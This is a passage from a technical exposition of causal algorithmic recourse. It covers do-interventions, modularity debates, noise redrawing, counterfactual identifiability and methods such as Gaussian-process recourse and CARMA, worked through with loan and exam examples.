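The second number is 42% lower than the first. The measure is also arbitrary. It treats waiting a year as equivalent to borrowing about $325 less, because the largest loan in the data happened to be 18,424. An applicant who needed the money this year would probably not consider the two equivalent.

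The causal method has an advantage here because it can use the shorter repayment period. KEEL lists periods from 4 to 72 months, so shortening the period by two months would have a cost of about 0.03. A method without a causal model that could also shorten the period could have reached the same final profile at a cost of about 0.09, which is still less than the cost of waiting six years. So it seems that the comparison method had to keep the period at 24 months.

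For 50 rejected people, the advice from the method without a causal model was more costly on average:

| Decision rule | Extra cost without the causal model |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 39% (± 24) |
| Decision tree | 65% (± 8) |

These percentages are relative to the causal advice, which takes less effort, so they aren't directly comparable with the 42%. The original advice to the 32-year-old took 73% more effort than the causal advice.

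The theory already implies that the causal advice can't require more effort in the model, so the experiment mainly shows how big the difference is. It doesn't show that the advice would work, because Karimi and colleagues judged success with the same equations they used to find the actions, and nobody in the data reapplied for a loan.

The equations were fitted to the data, but the graph was assumed. The 32-year-old's advice depends on the arrow from the amount to the repayment period. If the arrow ran the other way, because people first decide how long to be in debt and then borrow accordingly, borrowing $800 less would leave the period at 24 months. The model would probably still have rated him as risky, since otherwise the method without a causal model should have found this smaller change.

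The data also have problems. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the popular release records sex and marital status in a single variable, and its documentation contains wrong codings, one of which makes it look as if fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version, but the sample, according to its description, has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had.

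The mix-up about sex matters less for the counterfactuals than one might expect. An applicant's sex is the same before and after the action, so its contribution cancels in a linear equation. The mix-up could still distort the other estimates and the risk predictions.

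## When is a real action well described as a do-intervention?

Karimi and colleagues' method recommended that a 32-year-old German borrower wait a year and borrow $800 less. The calculation changes only age, loan amount and their descendants. Someone who waits a year also spends another year in the same job, and may save money or fall ill. The prediction applies to the borrower only if his actions match the changes made to the equations.

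### Fixing a value or adding to it

Suppose the rejected loan applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, takes a job that pays $80,000 and gets a $3,000 gift from a relative. The higher salary adds 30% of $5,000, or $1,500, to their savings, so their balance after the gift is $29,500. The total is 80,000 + 5 × 29,500 = 227,500, and the bank accepts. An analyst who writes the gift as do(X2 = 28,000), the old balance plus $3,000, gets 80,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 220,000 and predicts a rejection.

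The do-operator removes the balance equation, and the extra savings from the new job disappear with it. Karimi and colleagues call this a *hard* or structural intervention. Their *additive* intervention keeps the equation and adds an amount δ_i to the result:

new x_i = old x_i + δ_i + f_i(new parents) − f_i(old parents)

If none of the variable's parents change, both kinds of intervention give the same value. A $3,000 gift at an unchanged salary brings the balance to $28,000 either way. An analyst who tests the model one action at a time may therefore never notice the difference.

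The choice between a hard and an additive intervention also affects the advice. If $80,000 is the best salary the applicant can find, they need a balance of $29,000. With a hard intervention, the analyst tells them to find $4,000, but with an additive one, a gift of $2,500 is enough because the other $1,500 comes out of the new salary.

Whether the relative's help is an additive or a hard intervention depends on the arrangement. A cheque for $3,000 is additive. If the relative instead promises to top up the balance to $28,000, whatever the applicant has saved by then, the intervention is hard, because every dollar the applicant saves reduces the relative's contribution by a dollar. In the medical examples Karimi and colleagues give, injected insulin adds to what the patient's body produces and cannot switch off the body's own regulation, whereas an amputation is a hard intervention. They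 note that an SCM does not determine which form an action takes, so the analyst has to decide before searching for the lowest-cost action.

### What an applicant can act on

If no feature affects another, a feature changes only when the applicant acts on it, so "can't act on it" and "can't change it" mean the same thing. Once features have causes among the other features, the two come apart. Karimi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

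| Kind of feature | Example | What the analyst rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | race | actions on the feature or on any of its ancestors |
| Mutable but not actionable | credit score | actions on the feature itself |
| Actionable | bank balance | only actions that this applicant cannot carry out |

The rule about ancestors is needed because an action on a cause of a fixed feature would otherwise change that feature. The rule isn't needed for a credit score, because the score can rise when applicants earn or save more, even though they can't set it themselves.

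Whether an applicant can carry out an action may depend on their other features. Karimi and colleagues mention people on temporary visas, who cannot apply for credit, and patients who can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. In the surgery example, do(blood pressure = normal, surgery = yes) sets both values at once without specifying which comes first, so the analyst has to add the order as a separate constraint.

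They also treat age as actionable. This stretches the word, since everybody gets older whether or not they follow the advice.

### Actions that change several features at once

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. A new job raises the applicant's income but resets the length of employment. Waiting for a raise increases both.

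In one of their examples, an applicant could get credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer with the same employer. If the lender's rule is linear, a year of employment counts as much as $10,000 of income. An applicant who has been in their job for two years loses the equivalent of $20,000 by changing jobs, so the new job has to pay $25,000 more, not $5,000. If they stay and get a raise after three months, the raise only has to be $2,500, because the three months count as the other $2,500.

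The best advice also depends on how long each change takes. Barocas and colleagues note that an applicant who would need six months of gruelling work to secure the raise might as well wait the six months. Someone who needs the money now and could change jobs at once would prefer advice about income.

Karimi and colleagues call an action like this a "fat-hand" intervention and leave it for later work. One way to handle it is to add the action to the model as a variable of its own:

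income ← new job → length of employment

The analyst can then calculate the effect of do(new job = yes) with standard methods. This requires knowing how a new job affects each feature, but a lender's files may record that somebody's income rose and not why.

Waiting is also an action of this type. Waiting a year adds a year to the borrower's age and, if he keeps his job, a year to his length of employment. In the German model, do(age = 33) changes only age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. The six-year wait that the method without a causal model recommended would change much more than age.

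### What does it mean to set a credit score to 700?

Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 700 and a balance of $10,000. An applicant has a score of 660 and a balance of $12,000. Under the lender's rule, do(score = 700) leads to acceptance. But if the applicant raises the score to 700 by paying off a $4,000 credit card debt out of savings, their balance falls to $8,000 and the lender refuses. If the score instead rises to 700 because the credit bureau deletes a debt that was never theirs, the balance stays at $12,000 and the lender accepts. The outcome of "get your score up to 700" therefore depends on how the score rises.

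Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that observational studies of obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions on body mass index they are comparing. Diet and exercise, for example, may affect a person's mortality differently even if they lead to the same index. They conclude that these studies violate *consistency*, the condition that people who have a certain index have the same outcomes they would have had if an intervention had given it to them. They consider this condition necessary for meaningful causal inference. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a rule that several philosophers and statisticians have drawn from such cases, that X is suitable for study as a cause of Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X. They disagree about which interventions count as well defined.

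Pearl argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018) that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention, not to a diet or an exercise programme. The intervention sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity, so its effect doesn't depend on how obesity is changed. Consistency is a theorem in an SCM. An analyst interested in diet can calculate the effect of do(diet = z), which is a different quantity.

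He compares obesity with tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, each of which has side effects. We still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. Doctors likewise talk about the effects of blood pressure without listing the ways of lowering it.

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, explains what such an effect is good for when nobody can set X directly. Take a chain in which an intervention I affects X, and X affects Y:

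I → X → Y

If the equations are linear, with coefficient a for the effect of I on X and b for the effect of X on Y, the effect of I on Y is ab. If b is zero, no intervention that works only through X can change Y. If b is not zero, an analyst can use it to predict the effect of another intervention that works only through X before anyone tries it. Suppose a debt counselling programme raises scores by 20 points on average and lowers the interest rates people pay by 0.4 percentage points, entirely through the score. Each point then lowers rates by 0.02 percentage points, so a new programme that raises scores by 30 points should lower rates by 0.6 percentage points. Pearl adds that experiments on I can also refute a claim about the effect of X, although only indirectly.

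These are good reasons to keep do(score = 700) as a quantity in a model, but not to offer it as advice. The lender already knows how its rule responds to a score. The applicant wants to know what will happen if they pay off the card, which also reduces their balance. Because an intervention changes only the variable it sets and that variable's descendants, do(score = 700) leaves the applicant's debts and payment history unchanged. The closest real event is the bureau correcting a mistake.

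Similarly, Pearl says that a vague instruction such as "exercise at least half an hour a day" leaves several actions open and produces a range of values unless the analyst adds assumptions. "Get your score up to 700" is the same kind of instruction, and in the example the range includes both acceptance and refusal. The remedy is to add repayment to the model, with arrows to the score and the balance, and to advise on repayment. Barocas and colleagues observe that we can often translate a feature into an action only because we already have a causal model in mind. Writing that model down lets other people check it.

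### Can we always change one equation at a time?

The do-operator relies on the autonomy of the equations. Philosophers call a closely related assumption *modularity*, and Nancy Cartwright thinks it often fails.

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, uses a toaster as an example. When the toast is done, a lever moves, breaking the electrical circuit and pushing up the rack, to which it is bolted. The lever causes the rack to move, but nothing inside a working toaster can move the rack separately from the lever. Removing the bolts would make it a different machine, and the question was about how this one works. She also imagines a sealed device in which nobody can reach one part of the mechanism without disturbing all of it. If causation required modularity, we would have to say either that nobody can build such a device or that its parts do not cause one another to move.

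Suppose an employer's pay scale gives each grade a fixed salary and a fixed bonus, and a lender counts the two separately. Under the lender's rule, a bonus $4,000 higher may be enough for approval. The intervention do(bonus = old bonus + 4,000) is well defined in the model, but the applicant can't get the larger bonus without a promotion that also raises the salary. Somebody could change the bonus alone by rewriting the pay scale, but the applicant can act only on the grade.

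Cartwright separates two meanings of modularity. It can mean that each effect has a cause of its own that can vary without changing anything else, or that another system is possible with the same laws except for one. The do-operator relies on the second meaning, but most of her paper is about the first. Her only comment on the second is that she sees no reason to assume that the right alternative system always exists. The toaster is therefore a weaker objection to the do-operator than it first appears, though the pay scale shows that a mathematically possible system may be of no use to an applicant.

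The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended modularity by arguing that two effects of the same cause still differ in their complete causes, which include helping conditions and the absence of disturbances. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the machine a toaster of that design, and that disturbances usually break a causal relation instead of adjusting its result. Pearl argued that counterfactuals are ambiguous without modularity. Cartwright replies that any theory that always gives a yes or a no removes the ambiguity, so the argument doesn't support his theory in particular.

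Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend a connection between modularity and the causal Markov condition, which lets us split a joint distribution into one factor per variable. They argue that the condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. Their reasoning is roughly that once X's parents have fixed values, whatever still moves X behaves like an intervention on it. If X does not cause Y, those movements can't change Y, so X and Y must be independent given X's parents.

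After Cartwright criticised the argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accepted that it had gaps and reconstructed it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that giving up the causal Markov condition would mean accepting spontaneous correlations, which people who think of causes as means of manipulation do not expect. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, rejects their proof as invalid. She also objects that its premise says that a relation which passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

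Analysts don't have to wait for philosophers to agree about modularity, because even if it holds for most systems, they still have to ask whether the particular employer, lender or university lets an applicant change one thing without the other. A clean intervention isn't always necessary either. Cartwright shows that if an action affects the outcome through X and also by other routes, we can still calculate its result as long as we know how strong the other routes are. A clean intervention is the convenient case in which that strength is zero. In drug trials, for instance, taking a pill can make patients feel better whatever it contains, so researchers give the control group a placebo to make this effect the same in both groups. In the job example, we can raise income and change length of employment together, as long as we know that the two lost years are worth $20,000.

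### When part of the noise changes before the second attempt

Even an action that changes exactly one equation takes time, and the noise terms may change in the meantime. To model this, Plečko and colleagues divide the noise into a fixed part, such as ability, and a variable part, such as sleep, which a person draws again before the second attempt. Their *recourse SCM* consists of four things:

- the structural equations
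- the distribution P(u) of the noise before the action
- the action, do(R = r)
- the distribution P(u* | u) of the noise u* at the second attempt, given the noise u at the first

In their exam example, the pass mark is 1. X is 1 if a student attends office hours and 0 if not, and the score is:

T := X + 2·U1 − U2 + U3

U1 is ability, U2 is stress and U3 is sleep, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a student did not attend and scored 0, attending with the same noise adds exactly 1 to the score, and the student is certain to pass.

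Now suppose that ability stays the same but the student draws new values for stress and sleep. The calculation has three steps:

- The whole noise term, 2·U1 − U2 + U3, has variance 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 at each attempt. The two attempts share only the ability term, so their covariance is 4.
- The student's first noise term was 0. Given that, the second follows a normal distribution with mean (4/6) × 0 = 0 and variance 6 − 4²/6 = 10/3.
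- The new score is 1 plus this noise term, so the probability that it reaches 1 is 1/2.

A fixed-noise analysis therefore makes the student certain to pass after attending, when the actual chance is 50%. It also rules out passing without attending, which has a probability of 29%. Attending thus raises the student's chance of passing by about 21 percentage points.

Redrawing the noise does not always worsen the outlook, as the table shows for students who did not attend the first time but attend the second.

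| First score | Second score if the noise is fixed | Chance of passing if stress and sleep are redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, fail | 36% |
| 0 | 1, pass | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5, pass | 57% |

The weakest of these students probably had some bad luck, and a new draw is likely to be kinder.

If we knew that the student's ability was 1, which is above average, the new score would be 1 + 2 × 1 − U2 + U3, with mean 3 and variance 2, and the probability of passing would be about 0.92. The paper reports a mean of 2 and a probability of 0.76 because it counts ability once at that step, although its own equation counts it twice. The student with ability 1 scored 0 the first time because of stress and lack of sleep. The score alone does not distinguish this student from one of average ability who had an average day, so the estimate for both is 1/2.

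The same reasoning undermines the advice to the loan applicant, because a raise to $85,000 is just enough only if U2 stays at $2,500. Suppose half the variance of U2 comes from lasting habits and half from circumstances that change between applications. The expected value of U2 at the second application is then $1,250, and the probability of acceptance falls to 28%. To have a 90% chance, the applicant needs a raise of about $18,000. If all of U2 were redrawn, the probability at $85,000 would be 16%, the same as the acceptance rate if every applicant in the population were given that salary. Plečko and colleagues therefore look for the least demanding action that succeeds with at least a chosen probability.

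To make predictions from ordinary records, they need the noise to behave in a regular way. They call the requirements *post-recourse stability*:

- The noise terms of variables that are not descendants of the action stay the same.
- For descendants of the action, the fixed part of the noise stays the same, and the person draws the variable part from the same distribution as before.

Under these conditions, each variable provably has the same distribution after the action as before it, for any given values of its parents. If every student attended office hours and took the exam again, the scores would have mean 1 and variance 6, as did the first scores of the students who attended. The university can get this distribution from its existing records.

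The second condition fails if people do better on a repeated test because of practice, or worse because of nerves. In one version of the example, students on average sleep one standard deviation less and feel one standard deviation more stress before the second attempt. The share who would pass if everybody attended falls from 50% to 21%, and the chance of passing for the student who scored 0 falls from 50% to 14%.

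Plečko and colleagues consider the first condition natural, since the action does not affect those variables. For loans it seems quite strong. Salary is not a descendant of the balance, so the condition requires that a person who spends a year building up savings still has the same salary at the end of it, but some people will have lost their jobs by then.

Even when both conditions hold, the records do not show how much of the noise is fixed, because each person appears in them only once. The 28% for the loan applicant rests on a guess that half of U2 is fixed. Replacing that guess would require records of the same people before and after they act.

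### Feedback between features

People with large debts pay a lot of interest and have little left over, so they stay in debt. A graph of this has a cycle, debt → money left over → debt, which the usual models do not allow. The standard remedy is to give each variable a date.

Suppose a borrower owes $10,000 at 20% interest a year and has $5,000 a year left over before interest, all of which goes towards the debt. With D_t for the debt at the start of year t and S_t for what the borrower pays off during that year, the model is:

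- S_t := 5,000 − 0.2·D_t
- D_{t+1} := D_t − S_t

Debt in the first year affects repayments that year, which affect debt in the second year, and so on. No arrow points back in time, so the graph has no cycles. We can then calculate the effect of a $2,000 gift at the start of the first year.

| Debt at the start of | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Year 2 | $7,000 | $4,600 |
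| Year 3 | $3,400 | $520 |

The gift reduces the debt by $2,880 after two years, because the borrower also saves the interest. Adding dates shows that do(debt = 8,000) could mean two things. If it sets the debt once, in the first year, the borrower owes $520 at the start of the third. If it holds the debt at $8,000 every year, perhaps because the borrower spends the money that would have paid it down, they still owe $8,000 at that point.

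In a model with time-indexed variables, a decision can also be a cause. In *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, Gumucio and Zhang (2026) model each person's next profile as depending on both the current profile and the current decision. For example, an applicant who gets a loan has more debt the next time they apply. Gumucio and Zhang also prove that spreading effort over several steps is never worse than saving it all for the last one, if more effort never hurts and each extra unit achieves less than the one before.

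Dating the variables does not remove the need for causal knowledge. Gumucio and Zhang's method can use a causal graph if one is available. Otherwise it learns from data how profiles usually develop, and they promise only plausible trajectories, not identified effects. Dates also help only if the records are frequent enough. A bank that records debt and savings once a year misses the months in which they affected each other, so its data may again show a cycle between them.

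### Applicants who affect one another

In all the examples so far, the decision about an applicant depends only on that applicant. This is reasonable for a bank that lends to everybody above a threshold, but not for a university with a limited number of places.

Suppose a university has two places and four applicants, who score 90, 85, 80 and 75. It tells the applicant with 80 to gain 6 points and the one with 75 to gain 11, since 86 would have been enough for either of them. Each piece of advice is correct if nobody else acts. If both applicants follow it, three people have at least 86 points for two places, and the applicant with 85 loses their place without having changed anything.

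Statisticians call it *interference* when one applicant's score affects the decision about another. Representing it requires a single model of all the applicants, with arrows from each applicant's score to the decisions about the others. In that model, do(score = 86) for one applicant and for two at once are different interventions with different results. Whether advice to one applicant is correct therefore depends on how many others receive advice and follow it.

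Interference can also arise before the decision. If one applicant gets a better-paid job, another can't have it. Gumucio and Zhang set a single budget for helping all applicants over all time steps, so money spent on one person's training is not available for anyone else's. Their method therefore plans for everyone together. An analyst who worked out the cheapest action for each applicant separately could easily recommend more training than the budget would cover.

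## What can be predicted when the graph is known but the equations are not?

The loan applicant's record fits two savings equations. Under one the applicant would need a $10,000 raise, and under the other $9,375. Only one of the equations fits the bank's files as a whole. If each person saves their own fixed share of their salary, balances vary more among high earners than among low earners, so an analyst with enough records could tell which equation is right.

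Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the features an applicant changes have descendants in the graph, an analyst cannot in general guarantee success without knowing the true equations, regardless of the amount or type of data available.

### Two models that no data can separate

Plečko and colleagues prove this with a pair of models. Let X be 1 if an applicant has taken a preparatory course and 0 if not, and let W be their test score. Half of all applicants have taken the course, U is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the decision rule accepts anyone with a score of at least 1.

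- Model A: W := X + U
- Model B: W := X + U if X = 0, and W := X − U if X = 1

Among people who have not taken the course, W equals U in both models. Among those who have, W is 1 + U in model A and 1 − U in model B. The normal distribution is symmetric around 0, so U and −U have the same distribution, and the scores have mean 1 and variance 1 in both models. The two models therefore produce the same distribution of records.

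A randomised experiment would not distinguish the two models. Nothing in either model causes X, so the scores after do(X = 1) have the same distribution as the scores of people who chose to take the course, and that distribution is the same in both models. Setting W directly does not change X in either model.

For an applicant with X = 0 and W = 0.5, abduction gives U = 0.5 in both models. If the applicant takes the course, their score becomes 1.5 in model A, and the rule accepts them. In model B it stays at 0.5, and the rule rejects them again.

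The course adds one point on average in both models, but it helps different people. In model A, it leads to acceptance for anyone whose U is at least 0, and in model B for anyone whose U is at most 0. Model B could describe a beginners' course that holds back the strongest students. Among rejected people who have not taken the course, taking it would lead to acceptance for 41% in model A and 59% in model B.

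The proof by Karimi and colleagues uses a different pair of models, with a feature that takes whole-number values from 0 to K. For the same person and the same action, one model predicts 0 and the other predicts K. Since K can be arbitrarily large, so can the error from using the wrong model.

Even without the equations, an analyst can sometimes be certain that an intervention will be enough. Suppose the analyst knows only that a higher salary never reduces savings. A raise of $25,000 is then certain to be enough for the loan applicant, because their total reaches $225,000 even if their savings do not grow. However, this raise is two and a half times as large as the one they need.

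### Assuming that people keep their rank

One further assumption is enough to choose between models A and B. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves that if the noise U is independent of X, and W either rises with U at every value of X or falls with U at every value of X, the data determine what would have happened to each individual. Model B breaks the second condition because W rises with U for people without the course and falls with U for people with it.

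If W always rises with U, an applicant keeps their rank after taking the course. A score of 0.5 is at the 69th percentile among people who have not taken it, so the applicant's U is also at the 69th percentile. Their score after the course will then be at the 69th percentile among people who have taken it, which is 1.5 in the analyst's records.

The analyst does not need to recover the noise terms themselves. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) shows that two models agree on every counterfactual if we can translate the noise terms of one into those of the other and the equations then give the same results. For example, it makes no difference whether we measure U2 in dollars, in cents or as a percentile. We cannot translate model A into model B this way, because U would have to stay the same for people who did not take the course and change sign for people who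 did.

Data cannot confirm the assumption, because model A satisfies it and model B does not, yet both fit the same data. The problem also arises with continuous features. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives a similar pair of models in which X is normally distributed. In one model Y equals U, and in the other Y equals U when X is positive and −U when X is negative.

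The assumption that people keep their rank is therefore a judgement about each case. It seems reasonable for savings, because someone who is thrifty on $75,000 will probably be thrifty on $85,000. It is less convincing for a course that some students find much more useful than others.

### Averaging over many possible equations

Karimi and colleagues propose two methods for an analyst who knows the graph but not the equations. One of them assumes additive noise but leaves the shape of each function open:

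X_r := f_r(pa_r) + U_r, with U_r normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ_r²

The analyst places a *Gaussian process* on each f_r. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values of the function at any set of points are jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two points go together, and usually makes them more similar the closer the points are. The data then make some curves more probable than others. The calculation follows the usual three steps, but abduction and prediction now produce distributions instead of single numbers:

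- Abduction: split each recorded value into a part due to the curve and a part due to noise. If x is the list of recorded values of X_r and K is the matrix of kernel values for each pair of records, the noise terms have mean σ²(K + σ²I)⁻¹x and covariance σ²(I − σ²(K + σ²I)⁻¹), where I is the identity matrix.
- Prediction: draw many possible values of each descendant, in causal order, by adding the curve's value at the new parents to the applicant's noise term.

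Because the result is uncertain, the analyst also needs a safety margin. In this method h gives the predicted probability of a good outcome, and the lender accepts at 0.5. The analyst looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

average of h ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of h)

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. With γ = 2, the chance of acceptance is at least 80% whatever the shape of the distribution (Cantelli's inequality), and about 98% if h is roughly normal. Both figures assume that the model is right.

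We can see the effect in the loan model, using the bank's total in place of the predicted probability. Suppose the bank has records of only ten customers, and the analyst estimates from them that people save 30 cents of each extra dollar, with a standard error of about 2.5 cents. After a raise of $10,000, the applicant's expected total is the required $225,000, with a standard deviation of $1,250, so the chance of acceptance is only 50%. The raise has to be about $11,100 for the expected total to be two standard deviations above the requirement.

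With the same margin of two standard deviations, the formula that Karimi and colleagues publish for this distribution would give a much larger recommended raise, about $15,200. The formula adds the variance of the applicant's noise term to the variance of the curve at the new salary, which would be correct only if the two were independent. An analyst who puts the curve too high will put the applicant's noise too low by the same amount, so the errors largely cancel. In this example, the formula leaves the balance uncertain by about $1,400 even if the applicant does nothing, although we know that it would stay at $25,000.

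The rule for additive noise depends only on the difference between the new and old values of f, so the correct distribution uses the uncertainty of that difference. The published version will usually be too cautious, which makes the advice safer but more demanding for applicants.

A deeper limitation is that the method averages only over models with additive noise. Model B is not one of them, so its prior probability is zero. Given enough records from the course example, the method would predict with near certainty that the applicant would score 1.5, even if model B were true. The safety margin accounts for uncertainty about the shape of the curve, but not for the uncertainty that the impossibility proof concerns.

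### Predicting for people like the applicant

The other method drops the assumption about noise and settles for a less ambitious question. It estimates how often an action succeeds among people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action cannot affect. For an action on a set of features I, the procedure is:

- Keep the applicant's own values for all features that are neither in I nor descendants of I.
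- Set the features in I to their new values θ.
- Draw each descendant from its distribution among people with the same values of its parents, in causal order.
- Average h over many draws, and require the same safety margin as before.

If d is the set of descendants and nd the set of non-descendants, the distribution of the descendants is:

P(x_d | do(X_I = θ), x_nd) = product of P(x_r | pa_r) over all r in d, with X_I = θ and the applicant's own values for x_nd

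This is the truncated factorisation restricted to the descendants. The factors for the non-descendants drop out because the action doesn't affect those features and the analyst already knows their values. If the noise terms are independent, the analyst can estimate the remaining factors from records alone. Karimi and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder for this, a neural network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic values of a feature given its parents.

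In the course example, this subpopulation method gives a 50% chance of acceptance, whichever model is true. That is correct for the group, since half of the people who take the course score at least 1. For the applicant with a score of 0.5, the chance is 100% in model A and 0% in model B, so without further assumptions the data rule out neither certain acceptance nor certain rejection for this person.

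Salary affects every other feature in the loan model, so the group consists of everybody. The applicant's above-average savings no longer count in their favour. They need a salary of $90,000 for an even chance, and $100,000 for a margin of two standard deviations. If their noise term stayed unchanged, $85,000 would be just enough.

Karimi and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods based on what the noise terms represent. A prediction for the individual is appropriate if U mostly reflects lasting facts about the person, while the subpopulation method is better if U reflects circumstances that may be different at the next application. An analyst can also treat features differently, for instance by keeping a person's thrift fixed while redrawing their overtime pay.

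### Conditioning on the wrong features

It may seem wasteful that the subpopulation method ignores some of what the bank knows about an applicant. Why not look at people who match the applicant on every feature that the applicant does not act on? Plečko and colleagues show what goes wrong with an example of four yes-or-no features, where each U is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

- V1 := U1
- V2 := U2
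- V3 := 1 if V1 and U3 are both 1, and otherwise 0
- V4 := 1 if V2 or U4 is 1, and otherwise 0
- Decision: accept if V1 + V2 + V3 + V4 is at least 2.5

An applicant has 0 on all four features and considers do(V1 = 1, V4 = 1). To succeed, they also need V3 to become 1.

If the analyst sets V1 and V4 to 1 and then looks only at people with V2 = 0 and V3 = 0, everybody in that group has a total of 2, and the predicted chance of acceptance is 0. But V3 is a descendant of V1, so requiring V3 = 0 after the action selects the people for whom the action did not change V3.

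The three-step method gives a different answer. Before the action, V1 was 0, so V3 was 0 whatever the value of U3. The applicant's record therefore gives no information about U3, which is still 1 with probability 1/2. After the action, V3 equals U3, so the chance of acceptance is 1/2.

The subpopulation method also gives 1/2. It holds only V2 at the applicant's old value, because V3 is a descendant of V1, and the action sets V4. It draws V3 from its distribution among people with V1 = 1, half of whom have V3 = 1.

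Plečko and colleagues conclude from the example that advice to applicants requires some kind of counterfactual reasoning. The example is good evidence against conditioning on descendants, but not against the subpopulation method, which gets the right number without any counterfactuals. The answers for the group and for the individual agree here because the old value of V3 was uninformative. They are far apart in the loan model, where the old balance carries information about the applicant.

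### The loan experiments of 2020

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people, for whom they could calculate whether the advice would have worked. Their main test used a loan model loosely based on the German credit data, with seven features: age, gender, education, income, savings, loan amount and repayment period. They made up the equations from relationships that seemed intuitive to them, for example that savings grow with income only above a subsistence level. Applicants could act on education, income, savings and loan amount, while the repayment period could change only as a side effect.

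Advice was computed for 100 rejected applicants under each of three types of decision rule, with γ = 2.5, and checked against the true equations. All methods were given the correct graph. The cost is the size of the recommended changes as a percentage of each feature's range.

| Method | Success with logistic regression | Success with a neural network | Success with a random forest | Average cost with logistic regression |
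|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Straight lines fitted to the data | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Flexible curves fitted to the data | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian processes with a margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subpopulation method with a margin | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The fitted lines and curves did badly with logistic regression because the action that takes the least effort brings an applicant exactly to the threshold, so a small error in the wrong direction leads to another rejection. Gaussian processes raised the success rate from 19% to 100% for about 17% more effort. The simple methods did better with the random forest, probably because the search tried only ten values per feature and most of the actions it recommended took applicants past the threshold.

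Karimi and colleagues also tested the methods with only three features, using equations that were linear, curved, or had non-additive noise. Advice based on fitted straight lines worked for everyone when the true equations were linear, but for only 54% when they were curved. Gaussian processes succeeded for 95% to 100% across all three types. The subpopulation method succeeded for 89% with linear equations, 98% with curved ones and 100% with non-additive noise. Some of its failures are unavoidable because advice that works for most of a group can still fail a particular member. Even when it used the true distributions, the method succeeded for only 90% in the linear case.

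Penalising uncertainty also changed the advice people got. In the linear test, the best advice involved all three features for 19 of 100 people when it was based on the true equations, and for 74 when it was based on Gaussian processes. Setting a feature directly removes any doubt about how it would respond to changes in the others, so a method that penalises uncertainty will tend to recommend more changes at once.

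These results are less reassuring than they look. Karimi and colleagues judged success with each applicant's noise terms held fixed, which favours methods that predict for the individual. More importantly, every feature in all their test models rises with its own noise term, including in the models they call non-additive. People therefore always keep their rank, and no test contained anything like model B. The experiments show that a margin protects applicants against badly fitted curves, but they can't show that it protects them against the problem in the impossibility proof, which no data would reveal.

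### Advice in a millisecond

All these methods solve a separate optimisation problem for each applicant, which is slow. *CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) trains neural networks to produce the advice directly. One network chooses which features to change and another chooses the new values. A causal normalising flow, a neural network that converts features into noise terms and back, predicts the side effects. It learns from ordinary records and the causal graph, and it requires independent noise terms, an acyclic graph, and smooth equations that the network can invert to recover the noise.

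On 2,364 simulated applicants from the seven-feature loan model, CARMA returned an action for 99.94% (its coverage), and 99.95% of those actions succeeded in the true model (its true validity). Its actions had a 7% higher cost than those of a method that knew the true equations and searched for the best action for each person. A fast method that ignored causal links had about twice the cost. CARMA took 1.2 milliseconds per applicant, and the search took about 54 seconds.

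Speed may matter more to an online lender than the 7%, but CARMA's advice involved changing 2.9 features on average, compared with 1.9 for the best advice. Its average predicted probability was also well above the threshold, at 0.85 against 0.63, which helps explain why so little of the advice failed.

The flow represents each feature as an increasing function of its noise term, so it assumes that people keep their rank. In the course example, it would learn model A even if model B were true. The high validity was possible because the simulated applicants did keep their rank.

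### Records of the same people before and after

Some rejected applicants act and apply again. If their noise terms stay nearly the same, the second application shows what would have happened if they had acted before the first. In the course example, a score that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 is evidence for model A, and one that stays at 0.5 is evidence for model B. Karimi and colleagues argue that only counterfactual data could confirm the equations and that such data never exist, which is true when each person appears in the records once.

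Plečko and colleagues build a method on records of this kind, which they call *recourse data*. Since the noise can change between applications, they ask how closely a person's old rank predicts the new one. The rank of a value v_i is the share of people with the same parents who have that value or a lower one:

q_i = P(V_i ≤ v_i | pa_i)

The rank is an imperfect stand-in for the noise term because, like the exam score, it mixes lasting ability with luck on the day.

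A *copula* describes how two ranks go together. Plečko and colleagues use Frank's copula, which has a single parameter θ and gives the probability that the old rank is at most u and the new one at most v:

C(u, v) = −(1/θ) × log[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

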